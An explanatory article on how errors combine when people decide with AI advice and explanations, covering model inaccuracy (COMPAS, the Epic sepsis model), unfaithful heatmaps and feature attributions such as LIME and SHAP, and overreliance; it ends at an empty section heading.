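# How errors combine when a person decides with an AI tool and its explanation

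## The three layers and what counts as an error in each

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI tool gives advice on a case, and a person reads it and then decides. Radiologists work this way with some X-rays, loan officers with credit applications, and some American judges with bail and parole. The advice can be a prediction, a score or a recommendation. The models behind these tools are often too complicated for anyone to follow, so developers commonly show an explanation beside the advice, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of weighted factors or a paragraph of text. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

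Advice, explanation and decision form a pipeline whose overall error rate is the share of cases in which the final decision is wrong. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) say that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer gives a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. They call a breakdown in any of these an explanation failure. They add that because the process is sequential, failures may "interact, conflate, or even amplify one another", and they criticise most earlier work for studying each problem in isolation.

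### One X-ray, from image to decision

For example, a tool checks the chest X-ray of a hospital patient who is short of breath for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The tool receives only the image. A neural network converts the pixel values into a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.91. Because this is above the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the screen displays "pneumothorax suspected". The number and the label are the AI advice. The tool does not output the network's intermediate calculations.

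The explanation usually comes from a second program, which takes the image, the network and the score, works out which regions of the image affected the score most, and marks them in red on a heatmap. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method computes it after the network has been trained, usually as an approximation. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, point out that the modules for advice and explanation typically operate independently, though they communicate, and often use different techniques. The heatmap can therefore be inaccurate even when the score is right. The second program also has no information about whether the patient has a pneumothorax, so it will produce a heatmap whether the score is right or wrong. In some other tools, a language model writes both the advice and the rationale, or the advice comes from a short decision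 tree that a person can read without a second program.

The radiologist receives the image, the score and the heatmap, along with information the tool never had, such as earlier X-rays, the patient's history and a call from the ward. The output of this last layer is a report, which another doctor uses to decide whether to put in a chest drain (a tube that lets the air out).

### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

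AI advice is wrong when it disagrees with the truth about the case. For the X-ray, someone has to establish that truth by other means, such as a CT scan. The number of errors depends on the threshold as well as the network. If a patient has a pneumothorax and the network gives a score of 0.45, the advice is wrong with a threshold of 0.5 but right with a threshold of 0.4.

Faulty input also belongs to this layer, because it can make the advice wrong even when the formula is sound. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. The score uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent of each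 other).

Defining an error in the explanation is harder, because an explanation can be wrong about the tool or about the patient. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. Decision accuracy is whether the system's judgement is correct. Explanation accuracy is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgement, and it can be high or low whether or not the judgement is correct.

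Most of the literature calls explanation accuracy "faithfulness". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to humans. A third property, factual correctness, is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the case, regardless of how the tool reached its output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be both plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

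In the X-ray example, an explanation can be faithful, convincing or true without being all three. Suppose the patient does have a pneumothorax, a colleague has already put in a chest drain, and the network reacted to the tube. (Drains would be common in its training images of pneumothorax because they are a treatment for it.) The advice is right. A heatmap with the tube in red is faithful, but a radiologist will not find it a convincing reason, because a drain shows only that someone has already made the diagnosis. Suppose the explanation is instead a sentence: "The edge of the left lung is visible, with no lung markings beyond it." This is true of the patient and is what a radiologist would have written, but it is unfaithful because the lung edge played no part in the score. In a different patient, the network might react to a fold of skin that resembles a lung edge. The same sentence would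 then be fairly faithful and would convince a hurried reader, but it would be false.

Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable scientific model and a faithful explanation of it can together suggest hypotheses about a phenomenon, but cannot justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured without outside corroboration. Similarly, in the example of the X-ray with the drain, even a faithful heatmap adds no information about the state of the lung to what a reliable score already gave.

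Heatmaps raise a further difficulty because they contain no statement about the patient. As Rudin notes, a heatmap shows which part of the image the network uses but not what it does with that part. The radiologist supplies the rest, so strictly speaking only the radiologist's reading can be factually incorrect, though the heatmap itself can be unfaithful to the model. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) explain that when a heatmap covers an area in which a doctor recognises a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the model picked out the kidney or something else in the same place. They argue that this is less of a problem with health records, because a factor such as body mass index or blood glucose has a clear meaning on its own.

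Unfaithfulness and factual incorrectness count as errors of the explanation layer. Low plausibility does not, though plausibility strongly influences whether an error in the explanation affects the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive a user about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when a judge takes an explanation of a risk score to be the model's actual reasoning.

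They also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter. An explanation loses information because it approximates the model's process, so for any method one can find inputs where the explanation and the process differ. They would rather measure the degree of faithfulness, either for a given model and task or for a region of similar inputs. Anyone who reports an error rate for explanations therefore has to choose a threshold below which an explanation counts as unfaithful, much as the manufacturer chose 0.5.

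### Relying too much and too little

The simplest definition of an error at the last layer is a wrong final decision. Researchers usually also want to know how the decision relates to the advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. For a yes-or-no question, these two account for every wrong decision, since a person who rejects a wrong "yes" has said "no" and is right. With more options, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. For example, a radiologist can correctly reject "pneumothorax" and then settle on pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot.

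Both terms classify a person's decision by how the case turned out. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) counts the corresponding definition of "appropriate reliance" (agree with the AI when it is right, disagree when it is wrong) among methods that are not well grounded. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a person can't read the image by eye, accepting the advice is sensible every time, but five of those 100 decisions will still count as overreliance. The terms are therefore useful for counting errors but a poor basis for blaming the person who made them.

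Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the legal summary in JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, warns that it can lead clinicians to over-rely on software recommendations, especially when time is short. A radiologist who signs off every flag without looking at the image shows automation bias even when every flag is right. Another radiologist might study the image and the explanation carefully but be persuaded by a false rationale. That radiologist over-relies on the tool without automation bias, so a remedy for automation bias may not help.

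### A second source of error, or a check on the first

Rudin makes the best-known argument that explanations make matters worse. She describes the most common kind of explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box, meaning a model that is proprietary or too complicated for a human to understand. If the explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the black box and make it unnecessary. The explanation must therefore differ somewhere, which is why she writes that "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

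An explanation model can match another model's outputs while computing them differently. Rudin imagines one that reproduces a recidivism score by using race, when the score itself uses only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. Its predictions would match the score, but its account of how the score is computed would be false. A person who suspects a fault therefore "must troubleshoot two models rather than one". Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

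The argument is strongest when the explanation is a stand-in model and weaker when it is a partial statement. "The patient's age raised the score" leaves out nearly all of the calculation but may still be true, and being incomplete is a different fault from being wrong. Bove and colleagues go further and treat explanations computed directly from the network's gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) as faithful by design. Rudin would presumably reply, as she does about heatmaps, that an explanation can be correct and still omit so much that it makes no sense.

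Cabitza and colleagues raise a similar concern for users, that current explanation methods do not guarantee that an explanation is causal or even connected to the advice. Explanations can therefore be wrong, which adds a potential source of error. In their account, a plausible explanation can persuade someone to follow incorrect advice, and a poor one can lead someone to dismiss correct advice. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, call it ironic that XAI addresses the problem of complex models by adding another complex technical layer.

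The opposing view is that explanations act as a safeguard. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) hypothesise that a person who can scrutinise the logic behind a prediction can recognise when it is unfair, nonsensical or otherwise unreliable, though they were not convinced that experiments up to then had borne this out. Martens and colleagues, despite their warnings, list revealing erroneous reasoning so that someone can correct it as one of the five main purposes of explanations. Cinà and colleagues defend the idea for medicine. In their example, a clinician declines to trust a prediction because the explanation shows that the model gave no weight to laboratory results the clinician finds worrying. They concede that explanations can be inaccurate or deceiving and that XAI often adds layers of complexity, but they argue that every technology has failure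 modes and that users can learn to handle them.

American law has adopted a version of the safeguard view. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The pneumothorax tool would not qualify for this exemption, however good its explanation, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images.

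Both sides can be right about the same heatmap, because it can prevent an error for one patient and cause one for another. Suppose a patient has a chest drain for fluid around the lung but no pneumothorax, and the tool returns 0.91 because of the drain. The heatmap shows red on the drain, so the radiologist understands what has happened and discards the advice. For the earlier patient, who had both a drain and a pneumothorax, an identical heatmap may lead the radiologist to discard correct advice.

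Settling the dispute requires comparing the number of errors in final decisions with and without the explanation layer. It is not enough to show that explanations can be wrong or that they sometimes expose a mistake. A second radiologist also makes errors, but a hospital may still miss fewer fractures with two readers than with one. Nor is it enough to know whether explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These heatmaps completely misrepresent the model's reasoning, but users would still make better decisions with them because highlighted punctuation would reliably indicate bad advice.

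Counting only the AI errors that people catch can also mislead. Imagine 1,000 X-rays on which the tool is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. Without explanations, radiologists overrule 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and 20 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 60 + 20 = 80 wrong decisions. With explanations, they overrule 55 of the wrong outputs and 40 of the right ones, which leaves 45 + 40 = 85. The conditional error rate (how often the final decision is wrong within one kind of case) falls from 60% to 45% where the tool is wrong, so the explanations would look successful in a study of those cases alone. Over all 1,000 X-rays, however, they add five errors. Whether they do more harm than good also depends on the type of error, since a missed pneumothorax can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to another scan.

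## Errors that start in the AI tool

AI advice can be wrong before it is explained, either because the tool receives bad input or because its model handles good input badly. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error that arises within a stage a primary error, and one that bad input triggers a propagated error. They study self-driving cars, where a camera might record a noisy image in fog and the detection software might then miss a vehicle. They note that bad input makes a later error more likely but not certain, and that the later error doesn't show where it began. Similarly, a judge or doctor who sees a wrong score usually can't tell whether a typing mistake or the model caused it.

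### Wrong and missing inputs

The earlier figure that 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one typing mistake comes from 1 − 0.99^130, because each of the 130 entries has a 99% chance of being right. The average form contains 1.3 mistakes. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules about age and criminal history predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A form with three entries would contain a mistake about 3% of the time, though each entry would affect the result more.

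A mistake in the input does not always change the output. If someone types a defendant's age as 43 instead of 42, the risk category will probably stay the same. Suppose that a wrong entry has a 5% chance of changing the category. With 130 entries per form and a 1% error rate, about 6% of forms (1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^130) would get a different category than they would with correct data. The 5% is invented, and outsiders cannot calculate the real figure from COMPAS's formula because it is proprietary. According to Rudin, though, typing mistakes sometimes determine the outcome of bail decisions, so two people with identical records can receive different decisions by chance.

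A tool can also omit an input by design. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score includes the crime's seriousness will give that seriousness too little weight, even if every entry on the form is correct.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example of a tool that did worse in independent tests than in its developer's own. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

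Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a team at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at its own medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

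In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons why the tool was less accurate in Michigan's test than in Epic's own figures. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says that the two sides define sepsis and its timing differently, and does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. At least part of the drop from Epic's figures therefore reflects a stricter test rather than a difference between Michigan's patients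 and Epic's.

The patterns a model learns from one set of records may also not hold for other patients or in later years, a problem known as distribution shift. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three independent studies of the sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one of those studies, however, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, which may be the hospitals that most want help with sepsis.

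Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in live use at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site. To compare the versions fairly, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

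The new version is clearly better, but these figures probably overstate its performance. It cannot give a reliable score in the first hour of care without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the clinicians and the model missed was not counted as an error.

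### Uneven accuracy across groups

A tool can fail some groups more often than others within a single hospital system. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study that tested a separate model for children on 166,943 emergency visits at eight facilities in New York. The model caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, but only 22% of those among Black children. It also caught a smaller share among children under five and in smaller community hospitals.

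There were only 189 cases, so each group's figure depends on a small number of children and the size of the gap is uncertain. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis than the model does. It also cited a study in Atlanta in which children with sepsis received intravenous fluids faster after a hospital adopted the model. Different criteria could explain why the model caught so few cases overall, but they do not obviously explain why it did worse for Black children.

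Wong and colleagues found that, in adults, the accuracy of the second version followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis and did not depart much from this pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Each tool therefore needs to be checked for uneven accuracy in each group of patients.

### False alarms when the condition is rare

Even if a tool works equally well for every group, most of its alarms can be false when the condition is rare. For example, a tool might have 90% sensitivity (it detects 90% of people who have the condition) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who do not). If 2% of patients have the condition, 20 in 1,000 have it and 980 do not. The tool detects 18 of the 20 but also raises false alarms for 98 of the 980. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 15.5%, are correct.

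The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, and it changes with the prevalence of the condition (how common it is) even when the tool stays the same:

| Prevalence | True alarms per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A developer who tests the tool on equal numbers of sick and healthy people will therefore find its alarms far more reliable than staff on a hospital ward will. The tool's overall accuracy is 90% in all three rows, so accuracy does not show this difference. At 2% prevalence, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

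The sepsis data show the same effect. Of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But 26% of alerts were right in Oregon and only 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more common among the patients in the Oregon analysis (6.4%, compared with 1.8% in Cleveland). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* reports that the share of alerts that are right ranges from 5.8% to 54% across emergency departments and alert systems.

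These percentages can also depend on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge such models once per patient, although the models produce new predictions throughout a hospital stay. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold separately and found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 scores to identify one case of sepsis that began within four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts so that staff receive fewer, but this does not make each alert more accurate.

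When a condition is rare, people see explanations mostly alongside wrong advice. If the tool in the 2% example shows an explanation with every alarm, 98 of the 116 explanations give reasons for a false alarm. A person who accepts every alarm over-relies on the tool 98 times, while a person who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss some of the 18 real ones. The tool also clears 884 patients and is wrong about only two, so a doctor has little reason to doubt any particular all-clear and can easily overlook those two patients.

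### Stated confidence

Many tools also give a number that people read as confidence, such as the 0.91 on the pneumothorax screen. The tool is well calibrated if about 91% of the X-rays that score near 0.91 show a pneumothorax. Someone has to check this by comparing the scores with what turned out to be true, because a network's output can lie between 0 and 1 without being a probability. If only 60% of those X-rays show a pneumothorax, the tool is overconfident, and a radiologist who takes the score literally will trust it too much.

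A high AUROC does not guarantee good calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the stated risks much too low. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis in adult primary care patients* reports a test on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, in which one version of the model had an AUROC of 0.84. But 163 patients had sepsis, 1.5 times as many as the model predicted, so the predicted risks must have added up to about 109 cases.

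The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. The second Epic model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Georgia. Some difference is expected because each site had adjusted the model to its own records, but a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

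### Why average accuracy is not enough

A well-calibrated tool can be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. For example, two tools might each be right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays. The first gives 90% confidence every time. The second gives 98% confidence on 800 X-rays, of which it gets 16 wrong, and 58% on the other 200, of which it gets 84 wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both make 100 errors. A radiologist with time to re-examine 200 X-rays could pick the second tool's low-confidence ones, which include 84 of its errors. The first tool's scores are all the same, so the radiologist would have to pick at random and would find about 20 errors among the 200.

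A radiologist who knows only that the first tool is 90% accurate on average can estimate how many errors to expect but can't tell which X-rays need a second look. An explanation might help find them, as might a display of how often the tool has been right on similar cases.

People also catch fewer of the tool's errors when it fails on cases that they find hard. Radiologists can catch most of the tool's 100 errors by looking at the image if the errors are on X-rays that they read easily. They will correct far fewer if the errors are on X-rays that they also tend to misread, even though the tool's average accuracy is the same.

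Correct advice from the tool prevents an error only if the person would otherwise have been wrong. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the original Epic model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases studied. In 660 of these, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not treated in time.

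The second version seems to do better by this measure. Wong and colleagues compared its scores with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site. That leaves time for an alert to change what clinicians do, though the study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

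## Errors in computed explanations such as heatmaps and factor weights

A sepsis alert might come with a list of weighted factors, such as "heart rate +0.20, temperature +0.10, age −0.05", and a pneumothorax score might come with a heatmap. Both are feature attributions, which give each input (a factor in a record or a patch of an image) a number for its share in the output. The program that computes these numbers from the model can make errors. Even if the numbers are computed correctly, they may not answer the doctor's question, because different methods define an input's share differently.

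### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the best-known methods. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. It fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complicated model's outputs near that case and presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

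For an X-ray, the program divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It makes a few thousand copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the network's score for every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The patches with large positive weights become the highlighted part of the heatmap. In symbols, LIME picks the surrogate

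ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the case, f is the model, g is a candidate surrogate, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of patches still visible in that copy. L adds up the squared differences between the model's scores and the surrogate's. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) keeps the surrogate short by excluding formulas with more than K non-zero weights (10 in one of the paper's image examples).

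The random copies are one source of error. An image with 30 patches has about a billion possible copies, so two runs of 5,000 will use different ones and may pick different patches for the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the copies. Using more copies would help but take longer, and in 2016 a single explanation for a large image network took about 10 minutes.

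Adding more copies does not correct for a badly chosen neighbourhood. With a large σ, the surrogate averages over copies on which the network behaves differently than it does near the patient's X-ray. The copies also have grey holes, which real X-rays do not, so the network may react to the holes.

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They add that visible and hidden patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear surrogate can output any number, including "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Restricting the output to between 0 and 1 would fix this but make the weights harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits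 the copies and showing that figure to the user.

### What 90% agreement means

Rudin's example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time concerns a surrogate for all cases rather than for one. The 90% measures agreement with the model, not with the truth. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 850 of 1,000 cases, and a surrogate gives the same answer as the model on 900. The surrogate's own accuracy depends on where the 100 disagreements fall:

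| Where the 100 disagreements fall | Cases the surrogate gets right |
|---|---|
| All on cases the model gets right | 850 − 100 = 750 |
| Spread evenly over all cases | 850 − 85 + 15 = 780 |
| All on cases the model gets wrong | 850 + 100 = 950 |

The surrogate's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It equals 75% + 2d, where d is the share of all cases in which the surrogate is right and the model is wrong. The 90% figure is the same whether the disagreements fall on the model's errors, where a mismatch between advice and explanation is a useful warning, or on correct advice, where it is a false alarm.

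A surrogate that agrees with the model may still use different inputs, as in Rudin's imagined example about race. Rudin also gives a real example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all.

### Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values

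SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a baseline, such as an average patient. The calculation starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs one at a time to the patient's real values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It does this for every possible order of switching and averages the changes for each input. The attribution of input i is

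φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers plus the baseline output equal the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property.

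The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large model. Common versions of SHAP therefore sample the subsets, which brings back random variation. In an example from Martens and colleagues, two SHAP runs for the same loan applicant, with the same model and data but different random seeds, produce different sets of important factors.

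A user may not learn what they want to know even from an exact Shapley value. For example, two hypothetical sepsis alarms each take two inputs, fever and a fast pulse, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The AND alarm sounds only if the patient has both, and the OR alarm sounds if the patient has at least one. The patient in this example has both, so the input is (1,1), and the baseline is a patient with neither, (0,0).

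| Inputs switched to the patient's values | AND alarm | OR alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 |
| Fast pulse only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND alarm, fever adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In the OR alarm, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is again ½. The pulse gets ½ in both alarms by the same reasoning. If a nurse then finds that the thermometer was broken and the patient has no fever, the AND alarm stops and the OR alarm continues, even though their explanations were identical and correctly calculated.

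### The choice of baseline

The halves in this example also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a patient with a fever but a normal pulse, (1,0), then for the AND alarm the pulse gets 1 and the fever gets 0. For the OR alarm both inputs get 0, because it would have sounded for the baseline patient too. All these numbers are correct, but a doctor who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret them.

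A poorly chosen baseline can make an image heatmap miss evidence the network used. Integrated Gradients, a method related to SHAP, multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the network's average sensitivity to that pixel as the baseline is gradually changed into the real image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states that a single baseline is usually all zeros or all black. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so this baseline would give little weight to the trapped air of a pneumothorax.

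### Correlated inputs

SHAP depends on what the model would output if it had only some of the inputs. Lundberg and Lee define this as the average output over cases that share the known values. To simplify the computation, many programs assume that the inputs are independent and fill in the unknown values from other patients at random. If the inputs are correlated, the model has to score impossible patients, such as a newborn who weighs 90 kilograms. The training data included no such patients, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but they still count towards the explanation.

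Avoiding the shortcut of assuming independence can make an input that the model ignores appear to matter. Suppose that a record contains temperatures from an ear and a mouth thermometer that always agree, and the model uses only the ear reading. The ear reading gets all the credit under the independence assumption, but each reading gets half under the original definition, because knowing one temperature is as good as knowing the other. If the ignored input were race, the explanation could wrongly suggest that the model uses it.

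Correlation also makes explanations change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (without ties). If two inputs carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that places the same input first for both models is therefore wrong about one of them. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, they give the ratio between the two attributions as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, one of two equally informative inputs would get about 2.8 times the attribution of the other.

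One study reports unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, retraining the model can change the main reason for a refusal from income to debt-to-income ratio, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The theorem has a four-line proof, but the 68% is the researchers' own count. To stabilize the ranking, they average the attributions of at least 25 models and report a tie where two inputs can't be separated. This works, but the average describes a group of models rather than the one that gave the advice.

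### What an attribution can show about the model

Raising an input that has a positive attribution can lower the model's output, although people often expect it to raise the output. Both high and low body temperatures can be warning signs of sepsis. Suppose a model uses only temperature and predicts a risk of 2% at 37 °C and 10% at both 35 °C and 39 °C. With 37 °C as the baseline, temperature gets an attribution of +8 percentage points for a patient at either 35 °C or 39 °C. Warming the colder patient to 37 °C would lower the predicted risk to 2%.

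Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets what its own function would give it. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.) SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution alone how the model behaves near a case, for example whether its output rises or falls with temperature. For any such test, the theorem states that

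specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is no better than a coin flip, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%. The proof assumes that the baseline is some distance from the case. Whatever a flexible model does near the case, its behavior elsewhere can be changed to give the attribution any chosen value.

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that users can't count on SHAP to do better than guessing unless they know more about the model, not that every SHAP explanation is random. Linear models, for example, don't have this problem. The theorem also leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained 10 networks on each dataset, computed attributions for 20 test cases, and moved each input up and down by 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing.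 Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test is harsh because it treated single pixels as inputs, whereas a radiologist looks at regions.

They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example of the two alarms, setting fever to 0 and running the model again shows whether the alarm depends on the fever.

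### Small changes and conflicting methods

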